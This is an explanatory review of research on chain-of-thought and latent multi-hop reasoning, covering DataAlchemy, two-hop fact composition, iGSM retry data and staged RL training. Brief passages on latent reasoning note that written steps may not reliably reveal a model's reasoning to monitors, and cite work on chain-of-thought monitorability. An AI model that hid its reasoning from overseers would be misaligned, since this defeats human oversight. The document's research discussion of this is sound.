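DataAlchemy is the generator behind these experiments. Each problem is a string of letters followed by symbols for the operations to apply. The symbol [F1] stands for ROT13, which replaces every letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. The symbol [F2] stands for a shift that moves every letter one place to the left and the first letter to the end. (The paper's formal definition shifts to the right, but its worked examples shift to the left.) Here are both orders applied to the word APPLE:

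| Order | Start | After one operation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROT13, then shift | APPLE | NCCYR | CCYRN |
| Shift, then ROT13 | APPLE | PPLEA | CCYRN |

The answer is the same in either order because ROT13 replaces each letter in place, while the shift only rearranges the letters. Applying ROT13 twice changes nothing, since 13 + 13 = 26, the length of the alphabet.

Most of the experiments use four-letter strings, of which there are 26⁴ = 456,976. The training solutions give the string after the first operation, then the answer. The standard model has 4 layers and about 68,000 parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of the iGSM models. Zhao and colleagues repeated the main tests with other models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and found the same pattern of failures.

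### What happened when the problems changed

The main test asked for ROT13 twice. A solution counted as correct only if the written step and the answer both matched exactly:

| Pairs of operations in training | Correct on "ROT13 twice" |
|---|---|
| ROT13 twice | 100% |
| The three other pairs | 0.01% |
| ROT13, then shift | 0% |
| Shift twice | 0% |

After training on the three other pairs, the model got the first step right and then shifted the letters instead of applying ROT13 again. For APPL, it would write NCCY and then CCYN. The 0.01% is probably a coincidence. Zhao and colleagues traced some right answers in a related test to the string ANAN, which ROT13 turns into NANA. Shifting NANA or applying ROT13 to it gives ANAN. The two operations give the same result for only 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings, or about 0.006%.

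By contrast, models trained on one order of ROT13 and shift and tested on the other gave right answers with wrong steps. They followed the order from training, and both orders lead to the same answer. As with the multiplications by zero in iGSM, the wrong steps didn't change the answer because of the operations the designers had chosen.

To remove this coincidence, the researchers added an operation that reverses the string. Reversing and then shifting gives a different result from shifting and then reversing. Models trained on one order got no answers right on the other. When training included three of the four pairs of shift and reversal, the models solved 7% to 9% of problems with the missing pair.

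Changes in length were just as damaging. A model trained on four-letter strings solved no problems with two, three, five or six letters. Given the five letters IGLLQ, it answered with four, TYYV. Another model, trained only on applying ROT13 twice, was asked to apply it once to AABD. It wrote a long, garbled step and answered AABD, which is the result of applying it twice.

In the format tests, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced random tokens in the problem. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of changed tokens rose, and insertions did the most harm. But some of these changes affect more than the format. If a meaningless token replaces a letter, the solver can no longer know what that letter was, and deleting an operation symbol produces a different problem.

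The failures with new operations were easy to repair. A model could handle an unfamiliar pair of operations after fine-tuning on a 0.00015 share of new data. If that is a share of all the nearly 457,000 strings, it is about 70 examples. Zhao and colleagues consider this a patch that slightly extends what counts as familiar. But 70 examples can't contain the answers for all those strings, so the model must have learned something that applies to strings it hadn't seen with those operations.

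### What the training data left out

Some of these tests are impossible for any learner to solve. A model trained only on shifting twice has never seen the symbol [F1], and nothing in the problem explains that it means ROT13. A person who had studied the same examples couldn't know that either.

If a model is trained only on "ROT13, then shift", the two symbols always appear in the same order, so it can solve every training problem without reading them. It can also ignore the number of letters and the number of steps, which never vary in the training sets that led to complete failure.

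Training on three of the four pairs is a fairer test, because a learner could work out the missing pair from the others. But in training, a shift followed every time ROT13 came first. The shortcut "after ROT13, shift" therefore fits all the training data, and it produces exactly the error that the model made. With only two operations, withholding one pair always creates a pattern like this. A generator with ten operations could withhold one pair and still show each operation followed by at least nine different ones.

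Experiments on pretrained models support this explanation. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". When new instructions told the models to write 1 for up, 2 for down and so on, their success rate fell to nearly zero. The researchers then gave the new instructions but scored the answers by the old commands, and the success rate was close to its original level. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they had learned to ignore the instructions because these never changed during training. When training used random words for the four directions, the models learned to follow new instructions.

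DataAlchemy itself provides similar evidence. When Zhao and colleagues packed the training text into segments in a way that exposed the model to a range of effective lengths, the model did better on strings of unfamiliar length. Like the iGSM models, other models trained from scratch on more varied problems have also generalized beyond their training data. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, a transformer trained on problems of at most four steps generalized to a test set with problems of up to 11 steps. The DataAlchemy failures show what models learn from extremely uniform data, so they don't establish that written reasoning fails whenever a problem is new.

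### A bound that cannot predict failure

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem. A model's risk *R* is its average loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are. According to the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le R_{\text{train}} + \Lambda \cdot \Delta + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

Here Δ measures how different the test problems are from the training problems, Λ is a constant, and *n* is the number of training examples. The last term shrinks as *n* grows.

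This is an upper bound, so if Δ is small, the model can't do much worse on the test than in training. A large Δ allows a high error, but the actual error could still be zero, so the theorem can't show that a model will fail on unfamiliar problems.

In the proof, Δ is the total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no problems in common. The proof also shows that Λ is 2*B*, where *B* is the largest possible loss. For a test on a new pair of operations, Δ is 1, so the theorem bounds the risk by 2*B* plus the other terms, even though the risk can never exceed *B*. Once Δ reaches one half, the bound is at least *B*, so it holds for any system, whether it gets every problem right or every problem wrong.

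A second theorem in the appendix does predict failure, with a model's chance of success falling exponentially as a problem contains more new letters, operations and combinations. However, the proof assumes the point in dispute, that each new item multiplies the chance of success by a factor below 1.

Comparing whole problems also misses the main reason to write out steps, which is that a new problem may consist of familiar ones. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, give the example of 7 × 26. A model that has learned only to multiply single digits, multiply by 10, and add can still compute 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182, although no training problem looked like 7 × 26. They also prove that under some conditions small errors grow exponentially along the chain, so writing out steps can also hurt.

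Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, turn this idea into a bound for a chain of *T* steps with *k* tokens each:

$$R_{\text{chain}} \le \frac{Bk}{\log 2} \sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i,$$

where *Rᵢ* is the risk at step *i* when all earlier steps are correct. If a model is reliable at every step, it is reliable on the whole chain, even if it has never seen such a chain. This is an upper bound too, and the sum can grow with the number of steps.

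It also shows where DataAlchemy models go wrong. The model had often applied ROT13 as a second step, but never in a problem where ROT13 also came first. Its input at the second step includes the original problem as well as NCCY, so applying ROT13 to NCCY was a new step for this model.

### Fine-tuning pretrained models

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, Meta's LLaMA3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, on DataAlchemy problems to show that their conclusion extends beyond models trained from scratch. Both solved all problems of the kind they had been fine-tuned on. On new combinations of familiar operations, LLaMA solved 8.5% and Qwen 0.01%, and neither solved any of the less familiar problems. When fine-tuned on problems with two operations, LLaMA solved none with one or three, and Qwen solved only 0.26% of those with three. Changing 5% of the tokens reduced accuracy from 100%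 to 32% for LLaMA and to 10% for Qwen.

Pretraining evidently doesn't protect a model from the effects of this kind of data. But the experiment doesn't test how a pretrained model reasons without such fine-tuning. Each model was trained for 24,000 steps with 128 examples per step, or about 3 million examples, all in the same rigid format, which strongly favors ignoring anything else the model has learned. Before fine-tuning, the models' answers were random, which is unsurprising because the problems don't explain what [F1] means. A direct test of what pretraining contributes would describe the two operations in plain English and ask for a new combination, without fine-tuning.

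Liang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the data matters more than the fact of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, on strings of six symbols with five operations, such as reversing the string or removing duplicates. The training solutions recorded the current string and the remaining operations at every step. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over three runs:

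| Training problems | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Three steps | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Three and five steps | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Three steps, answers only | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |

With about 1,660 three-step examples, the model solved most nine-step problems. In other runs, one operation appeared in training only on its own, never in a chain, and accuracy on nine-step problems was still between 67% and 87%, depending on the operation. Average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68% when the solutions no longer recorded the remaining operations and the input to each step.

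All the nine-step problems lie outside the training distribution, so the theorem in the mirage paper gives the same empty bound for them as for DataAlchemy's failures. But Liang and colleagues changed several things at once, using more operations, more varied combinations, and names such as "Reverse" that a pretrained model may already understand. Their experiment shows that a pretrained model can learn to combine operations in new ways, but not how much pretraining contributes.

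Other results for pretrained models are mixed. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on models that already knew individual string operations. The models then solved unseen combinations, including longer ones than in training, but models given next-token training on the same data could not. This gives Zhao and colleagues some support on training by imitation. In *OMEGA* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but the gains did not reliably extend to problems that combined those skills. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on long written solutions can improve performance in other subjects, depending on the quality of the data, the base model and the length of training. Performance sometimes fell before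 it rose, so researchers who stopped training early would have seen only the decline.

### Critics, defenders and new proofs

In his August 2025 blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Sean Goedecke objects that DataAlchemy tests computation rather than reasoning. Reasoning models write in ordinary language, consider alternatives, and often change course with words like "wait". A DataAlchemy solution has one correct next step at every point and no way to go back. This difference is a good reason not to treat the task as a model of everything a chatbot does, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the failures, since following two instructions in an unfamiliar combination should be easier than choosing between strategies.

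Goedecke also argues that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to reason. The experiments with 3-billion-parameter models and with fine-tuned models largely address this objection, although a larger network still can't learn from variety that its training data lacks. His remaining objection is that the paper never compares models with people, who also rely on familiar templates and do badly outside their own field. Such a comparison would also have revealed a more basic issue, which is that some of the problems can't be solved from the training examples.

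He doesn't object to training toy models, only to the sweeping claims about "real" reasoning. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that strings of letters may not capture the richness and ambiguity of natural language. They also note that nobody outside the companies knows what commercial models were trained on, which makes it hard to measure how unfamiliar a question is. This is a serious problem for their thesis, because a defender can attribute any surprising success to contamination.

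Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an essay from July 2026, covers the wider dispute but doesn't discuss DataAlchemy. Subbarao Kambhampati, whose work on invalid traces came up earlier, suggests that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the written steps help the model retrieve an answer, as mumbling can jog a person's memory, but they needn't describe how the model finds it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replies that a prominent set of negative results from Apple researchers reflected a training quirk of models that are now obsolete. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell accepts that writing out steps improves results, but says that the text may not reflect what happens inside the model and that much of it can be removed.

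The essay also reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, in a single attempt. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, but Quanta Magazine quotes Bubeck as saying that OpenAI's model needed no such help.

A proof that nobody had found before can't have appeared whole in the training data. Its individual steps may have been familiar, but calling it "in distribution" for that reason would extend the term to new combinations of familiar steps, which the DataAlchemy models couldn't produce. The 2026 results therefore rule out the broad claim that written reasoning stops working outside the training distribution. They are compatible with Mitchell's narrower point, because a correct proof doesn't show that the text before it describes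 how the model found it.

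## Two-step questions answered without written reasoning

LEGO and iGSM problems contain the facts a model needs. But to answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a model has to recall two facts from its parameters: John Lennon performed the song, and he married Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and Lennon, whom the question doesn't name, is the bridge. Models usually succeed if they can write down the bridge first, but they often fail when they have to answer at once, even if they can answer both halves separately. In 2023, Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap and found that it didn't shrink as pretrained models got larger.

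### Invented facts in small models

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, generated 2,000 entities, each with 20 random facts linking it to other entities. In their illustration, one fact is that Barack's wife is Michelle and another is that Michelle was born in 1964, though the real data used arbitrary tokens. They trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on all 40,000 single facts and, in a typical run, about 270,000 two-step facts, such as the year Barack's wife was born. They kept 5% of the single facts out of every two-step training example.

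The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 training steps, and until then it answered at most 9% of new two-step questions correctly. Wang and colleagues kept training it, and its accuracy approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. But the model succeeded only on new combinations of facts that had appeared in other two-step examples. On questions built from the 5% of facts it had seen only individually, it still answered none correctly after 2 million training steps.

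To find out what had changed during the long training, Wang and colleagues swapped activations between runs, much as Wu and colleagues did for variable binding. At first the model had apparently memorized each two-step fact separately. Later, the lower layers looked up the bridge, and the layers after the fifth used it to look up the answer.

The two-stage method takes less storage. For every 100 single facts there were 720 two-step ones, so a model that memorizes everything has to store 820 facts. A model that works in two stages needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 200. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that favours compact solutions. The switch happened sooner with a stronger penalty or a higher share of two-step examples. With 18 two-step examples per single fact, the model got 97% of new questions right before it had finished fitting the training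 data.

The need for two copies also explains the failure on the remaining 5%. A transformer runs through its layers once, in a fixed order. By the time the lower layers have found Michelle, only the upper layers are left, so her year of birth has to be stored there too. A model can learn the single fact "Michelle was born in 1964" by storing it in the lower layers alone. Adding a copy in the upper layers lowers the training loss only if a two-step example uses this fact in its second step, and there were no such examples for the 5%. Wang and colleagues checked that the model had found the right bridge by layer 5 in these cases, so the second lookup must have failed.

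If this is right, the problem should go away when the two lookups can happen at the same time, as in comparing two people's ages, where neither lookup depends on the other. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of model on comparisons between invented entities, again keeping some single facts out of every training comparison. After long training, the model could use those facts in comparisons too. Both lookups happened in the lower layers, so one copy of each fact was enough. Letting layers share parameters also improved the original two-step results, since a fact stored once is then available at several depths. ALBERT, which repeats a single layer, had a similar advantage on LEGO.

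The same failure occurs with English text. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, with five wordings of each. The models recalled about 97% of the single facts but answered almost no questions like "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" The researchers then added two-step statements about some of the people to the training data, in nine mixtures of formats. In the best case, the model correctly answered 76% of the two-step test questions about these people but only 1% of those about the others, although it still recalled 82% of the others' single facts. Statements that named the bridge helped only if the model also saw some that omitted it. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations about particular people rather than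 a general method of combining facts.

### Teaching invented facts to pretrained models

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, studied the same question in pretrained models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on 693 invented pairs of facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-step question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both with and without written steps. They then tested the models on the same question for the other 243 pairs.

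The models recalled the single facts and could mostly combine them in writing. Without written steps, their accuracy was no better than chance. The two open models assigned the correct answer about the same probability as an answer taken from a random other test question. The first version of the paper called this "the two-hop curse". These models failed in the same way as those Wang and colleagues studied, although they were much larger and had already learned from natural text.

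Layer order may not be the cause. Balesni and colleagues tested that explanation by teaching Llama 3 8B the first fact of each pair while changing only the lower layers, and the second fact while changing only layers further up. If order were the only obstacle, this training should have removed the problem. Even facts scattered at random would be in the right order about half the time. Yet the model still performed close to chance. The staged training also weakened, but did not eliminate, the model's recall of single facts, which makes the test less conclusive.

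Balesni and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for representing the bridge in its activations at layer 10. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones. They speculate that a model learns "Hay" as an output when it is trained on Russ's marriage and as an input when it is trained on Hay's birthplace, and that the two representations don't match. Writing the name down would solve this by turning the output into an input.

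Three changes to the set-up did produce correct answers without written steps. In one, both facts of a pair always appeared in the same training document. This is weak evidence of two-step reasoning, because the model could have learned to link Russ directly to Showing. In another, the researchers skipped fine-tuning and put the facts in the prompt, mixed with ten unrelated pairs. Llama 3 8B then answered some questions correctly, but Allen-Zhu's pretrained models of the same size mostly guessed on a similar test.

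The most informative change made only the first fact fictional. For instance, Llama 3 8B learned that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and was then asked who created her favourite language. The fact about Scala's creator had to come from pretraining. Across 17 such sets of facts, the model answered about 20% of two-step questions correctly. It could recall the real-world fact only about 65% of the time, so it succeeded in roughly a third of the cases where it could have. The model could not have memorized the answers, because no document could have linked the fictional Nadia to Scala's creator.

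Balesni and colleagues were surprised by this result and did not explain it. It fits one part of the small-model account. All 17 sets put the invented fact first, and Wang and colleagues' model had no trouble with the first lookup, even for facts it had never combined. The second fact was about a real thing, which had probably appeared in many contexts during pretraining. If this is why the model succeeded, questions with a real first fact and an invented second one should be much harder.

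The later experiments show that language models can combine facts without writing, so reading their written steps can't be assumed to be a reliable way to monitor them. The researchers warn that someone who had run only the first experiment could have concluded the opposite.

### Facts learned in pretraining

Tests on real facts can instead overstate a model's ability to combine facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the answer, the United States, simply because Johansson and the United States often appear in the same texts. The paper therefore excludes questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Balesni and colleagues read their results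 as evidence that memorized answers explain much, though not all, of the earlier success on real facts.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, examined activations in six pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They dropped questions that a model could still answer with the song title or the word "performer" removed. To read an activation, they inserted it into a different prompt that asks for a description and let the model continue. On questions that LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge first became readable at layer 8 of 40 on average, and the answer at layer 17. This roughly matches the order Wang and colleagues found, although the method recovered the bridge in only about half of the cases.

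Some of the failures also fit the layer-order explanation. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later on average when the model got the question wrong. Biran and colleagues then copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one, which lets the model use its lower layers again. For up to 66% of the wrong answers, copying between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. That figure is an upper limit on what the method can repair, because finding a pair that worked required trying many and checking the results against the known answer.

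*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives stronger evidence that a pretrained model uses the bridge. The researchers asked this small commercial model to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". When they replaced activations that represented Texas with ones that represented California, taken from the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, so a single answer can depend on both reasoning and a shortcut. The study presents selected successes, and its method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

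The two stages don't always appear in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that in Llama 3, the final answer often becomes readable before the first bridge does, and that this happens more in longer chains. The model may be using a shortcut or working on several steps at once. Being able to read a value from an activation also doesn't show when the model uses that value, as Chen and colleagues found for short programs. Doing two lookups in sequence is therefore one of several ways pretrained models reach the answer.

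### Longer chains in 2026

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, wrote questions that link unrelated facts, to make memorized answers unlikely. One asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. In some tests he added meaningless filler after the question, a count from 1 to 300. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

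| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60 | 34 |

No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Users can't switch off Gemini's written reasoning, so Greenblatt counted its answers as wrong if they came with any reasoning. He thinks there is a bit less than a 10% chance that undisclosed reasoning greatly inflated Gemini's scores.

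Two of his other tests mirror the experiments on invented facts. In the first, models were better at adding up several recalled numbers, which they can look up in parallel, than at following a chain of the same length, though the gap was smaller than he had expected. In the second, the prompt contained tables of all the relevant facts and repeated the question. Claude Opus 4.5 then answered all the two-step and three-step questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-step ones.

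By September 2026, the limit had moved. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, most of them chains of facts. Four of them ask for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one who gave his name to the airport of a certain capital city. The easiest version names the city, Belgrade, and the others describe it from further and further away:

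| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| Last capital downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can do four or five steps and Sol two or three. Each percentage comes from asking one question 20 to 50 times, so it measures how reliably the model answers that question. Another question of the same length could give a very different percentage. Still, he made up many of the questions himself, and Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

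The jump may come from Astra's design. According to press reports quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), Astra uses "recurrent depth", meaning it passes its activations through the same layers more than once. Subramani suggests that this gives it several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers. Wang and colleagues had proposed the same remedy, based on work with a small model and invented facts. But nobody has published results comparing Astra with an otherwise identical model that lacks the loop, and Subramani notes that OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence. Models' ability to reason without written steps was also rising before Astra. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that this ability increases whenever models get better at predicting text.

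### New combinations and new facts

Wang and colleagues ran two tests, which correspond to different experiments on pretrained models. In one, their small model had to combine facts in new ways after using each of them in other combinations, and it succeeded after long training. The questions put to frontier models are probably of this kind. Few texts connect rubidium with a Nobel laureate, but many use the winner of a given year's prize as a step towards another fact, such as the winner's birthplace. Success on these questions agrees with the small model's result.

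The small model failed on facts that it had never used in combination. This failure carried over to pretrained models, at least for facts taught by fine-tuning and for models of the GPT-4o generation. The layer-order explanation carried over only partly. Bridges often appear before answers in pretrained models, but putting invented facts in the right layers wasn't enough to make them usable. The broader conclusion that transformers can't combine stored facts without written reasoning has not held up.

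Tests with invented facts probably understate what a pretrained model can do. In Balesni and colleagues' data, each bridge appeared in two single facts and at most one two-step fact, whereas a real person or programming language appears in many connections in pretraining data. Tests with real facts can overstate the same ability, because some of those connections contain the answer. Pairing an invented first fact with a real second one avoids both problems, but Balesni and colleagues tried this only on a model with 8 billion parameters, so their 20% is weak evidence of what current frontier models would score.

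## Error correction and reinforcement learning in a controlled pipeline

Developers train a chatbot in several stages, and a reasoning skill could come from any of them. To find out which, two studies train small models in stages on generated arithmetic, so the experimenters know what they taught the models at each stage.

### Learning from mistakes and corrections

In a follow-up to their iGSM study, Ye and colleagues asked whether a model can learn to correct an error as soon as it makes one. The most common error on iGSM is to start computing a quantity before the values it depends on are available. The model can't delete the quantity's name after writing it.

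The original study's probe for whether a quantity can be computed next often detects the error at this point. It classified about 60% of these premature quantities as not yet computable. Ye and colleagues first used the probe to trigger retries. Whenever it detected an error, they deleted the sentence and let the model try again, up to 10 times per solution. Accuracy on problems with 23 operations rose only from 78% to 80%, although the probe is 99% accurate overall. Using a perfect detector instead raised accuracy much more.

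They then put corrections into the training data. At the start of each solution sentence, the program inserted, with a fixed probability, a quantity that could not be computed yet, followed by a special token meaning "go back". The correct sentence came next. Ye and colleagues call this retry data. All models trained from scratch on the same number of tokens, so those with more mistakes in their data saw fewer problems. These are the percentages of problems solved at the highest difficulty tested:

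| Chance of an inserted mistake | 23 operations (up to 15 in training) | 32 operations (up to 21 in training) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7 | 84.0 |
| 5% | 83.9 | 86.9 |
| 10% | 90.6 | 87.2 |
| 20% | 91.6 | 91.7 |
| 40% | 90.6 | 94.8 |
| 50% | 93.6 | 93.9 |

A model can learn from many mistakes without making more of them because the mistakes are random. Suppose two quantities could correctly come next and eight could not. Even with a 50% chance of a mistake, each correct quantity has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that picks the most likely continuation still gets a correct one. Models trained with a 20% chance of a mistake went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Excluding the mistakes from what the model learned to predict made little difference.

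Real solutions rarely come with labelled errors, so Ye and colleagues also tried making fake mistakes by inserting a quantity from later in the same solution, even if it could already have been computed. At a rate of 20%, this worked almost as well as real mistakes, with 91.0% accuracy at 23 operations. At 50%, accuracy fell to 61.1%, so the rate has to be chosen more carefully than with real mistakes.

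### Can fine-tuning add the skill later?

Ye and colleagues also took a model trained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned it on retry data with a 20% chance of a mistake. They mostly used LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original parameters and trains only a small number of added ones. On problems with 23 operations, accuracy was between 63% and 79%, depending on the settings, so at best the model barely improved. Fine-tuning all the parameters raised accuracy to 88%, but this took as much training as training a new model on retry data from scratch.

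From this they conclude that developers should include corrections in pretraining, and they "strongly discourage" using fine-tuning to teach error correction. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a small adjustment was not enough for a model that had never seen a correction. Full fine-tuning worked, so the skill doesn't have to come from pretraining.

Ye and colleagues assumed that the web text used for pretraining contains few immediate corrections because people delete their errors before publishing. Even so, reasoning models released since 2024 often change course in the middle of a solution. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) summarizes experiments by Gandhi and colleagues on where this ability comes from. Pretrained models that already checked their work and backtracked improved more under reinforcement learning than models that didn't. Training the weaker models further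 on text with many examples of this behaviour substantially increased their gains from it. This agrees with the iGSM result that earlier exposure to corrections matters.

The claim about light fine-tuning has less support. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples was enough for a pretrained model to match o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It argues that the model could already reason and only had to learn to write its reasoning out. This result is compatible with the iGSM experiment, because a model that has read trillions of tokens has probably seen many corrections, while the iGSM model had seen none. That difference also makes the iGSM result a poor guide to fine-tuning pretrained models. To test the claim directly, researchers would have to pretrain two models on natural text, one of them with corrections removed from its corpus,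 and then fine-tune both.

### A pipeline with known contents

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, built a small version of the whole training process. Their problems come from GSM-Infinite, a generator that, like iGSM's, starts from a dependency graph. It then turns the graph into a story about zoo animals, schools or film festivals, so problems with the same structure can have different settings. Some problems give a total and ask for one of its parts. In simpler wording, one example is:

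> Westhaven has 3 high schools, 3 elementary schools and 2 medical schools.  
> Brightford has as many medical schools as Westhaven has schools.  
> Evervale has twice as many medical schools as Brightford.  
> Evervale has 2 more elementary schools than high schools, and 22 schools in all.  
> How many high schools does Evervale have?

Westhaven has 8 schools, so Brightford has 8 medical schools and Evervale has 16. If Evervale has *x* high schools, then *x* + (*x* + 2) + 16 = 22, so *x* is 2.

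The model has 100 million parameters and 12 layers, and goes through up to three stages:

| Stage | Problems | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training from scratch | 10 billion tokens, 2 to 10 operations | Next-token training |
| Mid-training (in one experiment) | Mostly 11 to 14 operations | Next-token training |
| Reinforcement learning | About 200,000 problems, difficulty varied | GRPO |

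Mid-training is a stage that many developers now place between pretraining and reinforcement learning, with data closer to the tasks that follow. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes a group of *G* solutions to the same problem, and each solution *i* gets a reward *Rᵢ*, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then compares the solution with the rest of its group:

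$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{stdev}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Training makes solutions with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Zhang and colleagues test whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@128, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. If pass@128 rises too, the model can solve problems it previously couldn't solve within 128 attempts.

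Checking only the final answer would make pass@128 useless for problems with easily guessed answers, because a model that guesses right 5% of the time would score 99.9%. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a solution as correct only if every needed step and the final answer are right. They check the steps against the dependency graph, much as Puduppully and colleagues did on iGSM.

### When reinforcement learning adds something

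Before reinforcement learning, the model had a pass@128 of nearly 100% on problems with 2 to 10 operations. It solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems from four difficulty ranges.

Zhang and colleagues found that on problems with up to 10 operations, training on any of the ranges raised pass@1 but not pass@128. On harder problems, training on 11 to 14 operations worked best, raising pass@128 on both of the harder ranges by up to 42 percentage points. Training on 17 to 20 operations achieved little, as expected if nearly every attempt fails and GRPO has almost no successes to compare with the failures. They call the productive range the model's "edge of competence".

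They describe a rise in pass@128 as a "true" gain in capability, but the rise can also come from reinforcement learning making very rare solutions common. A solution the model writes once in 10,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of appearing in 128. The difference hardly matters to a user, but it affects whether the result supports the claim that reinforcement learning creates skills from nothing.

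Another experiment varied the share of school problems in the data the model trained on before reinforcement learning. These problems had only two operations, while most of the data consisted of zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations. Reinforcement learning then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems, at all difficulties. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the initial data, the model failed to learn longer school problems. With 1%, it learned to solve school problems with up to 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

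The 1% threshold doesn't always apply. In a related experiment, 0.1% was enough when the school problems in the initial data covered the full range of difficulty, even if reinforcement learning included only zoo problems. All of these models were initially trained on the same number of tokens, 10 billion, so the results don't show whether the percentage or the absolute number of examples matters. For a web corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 1% would be 100 billion tokens about a subject, whereas the absolute number used in these experiments would be only 100 million.

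To measure the value of mid-training, Zhang and colleagues compared different ways to divide a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning takes about 5/3 as much computation per token as next-token training, because the model must write a solution and a reference copy must evaluate it before the parameters are updated. Combining mid-training with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Giving reinforcement learning a small share of the computation produced the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, but a large share was better for the hardest problems.

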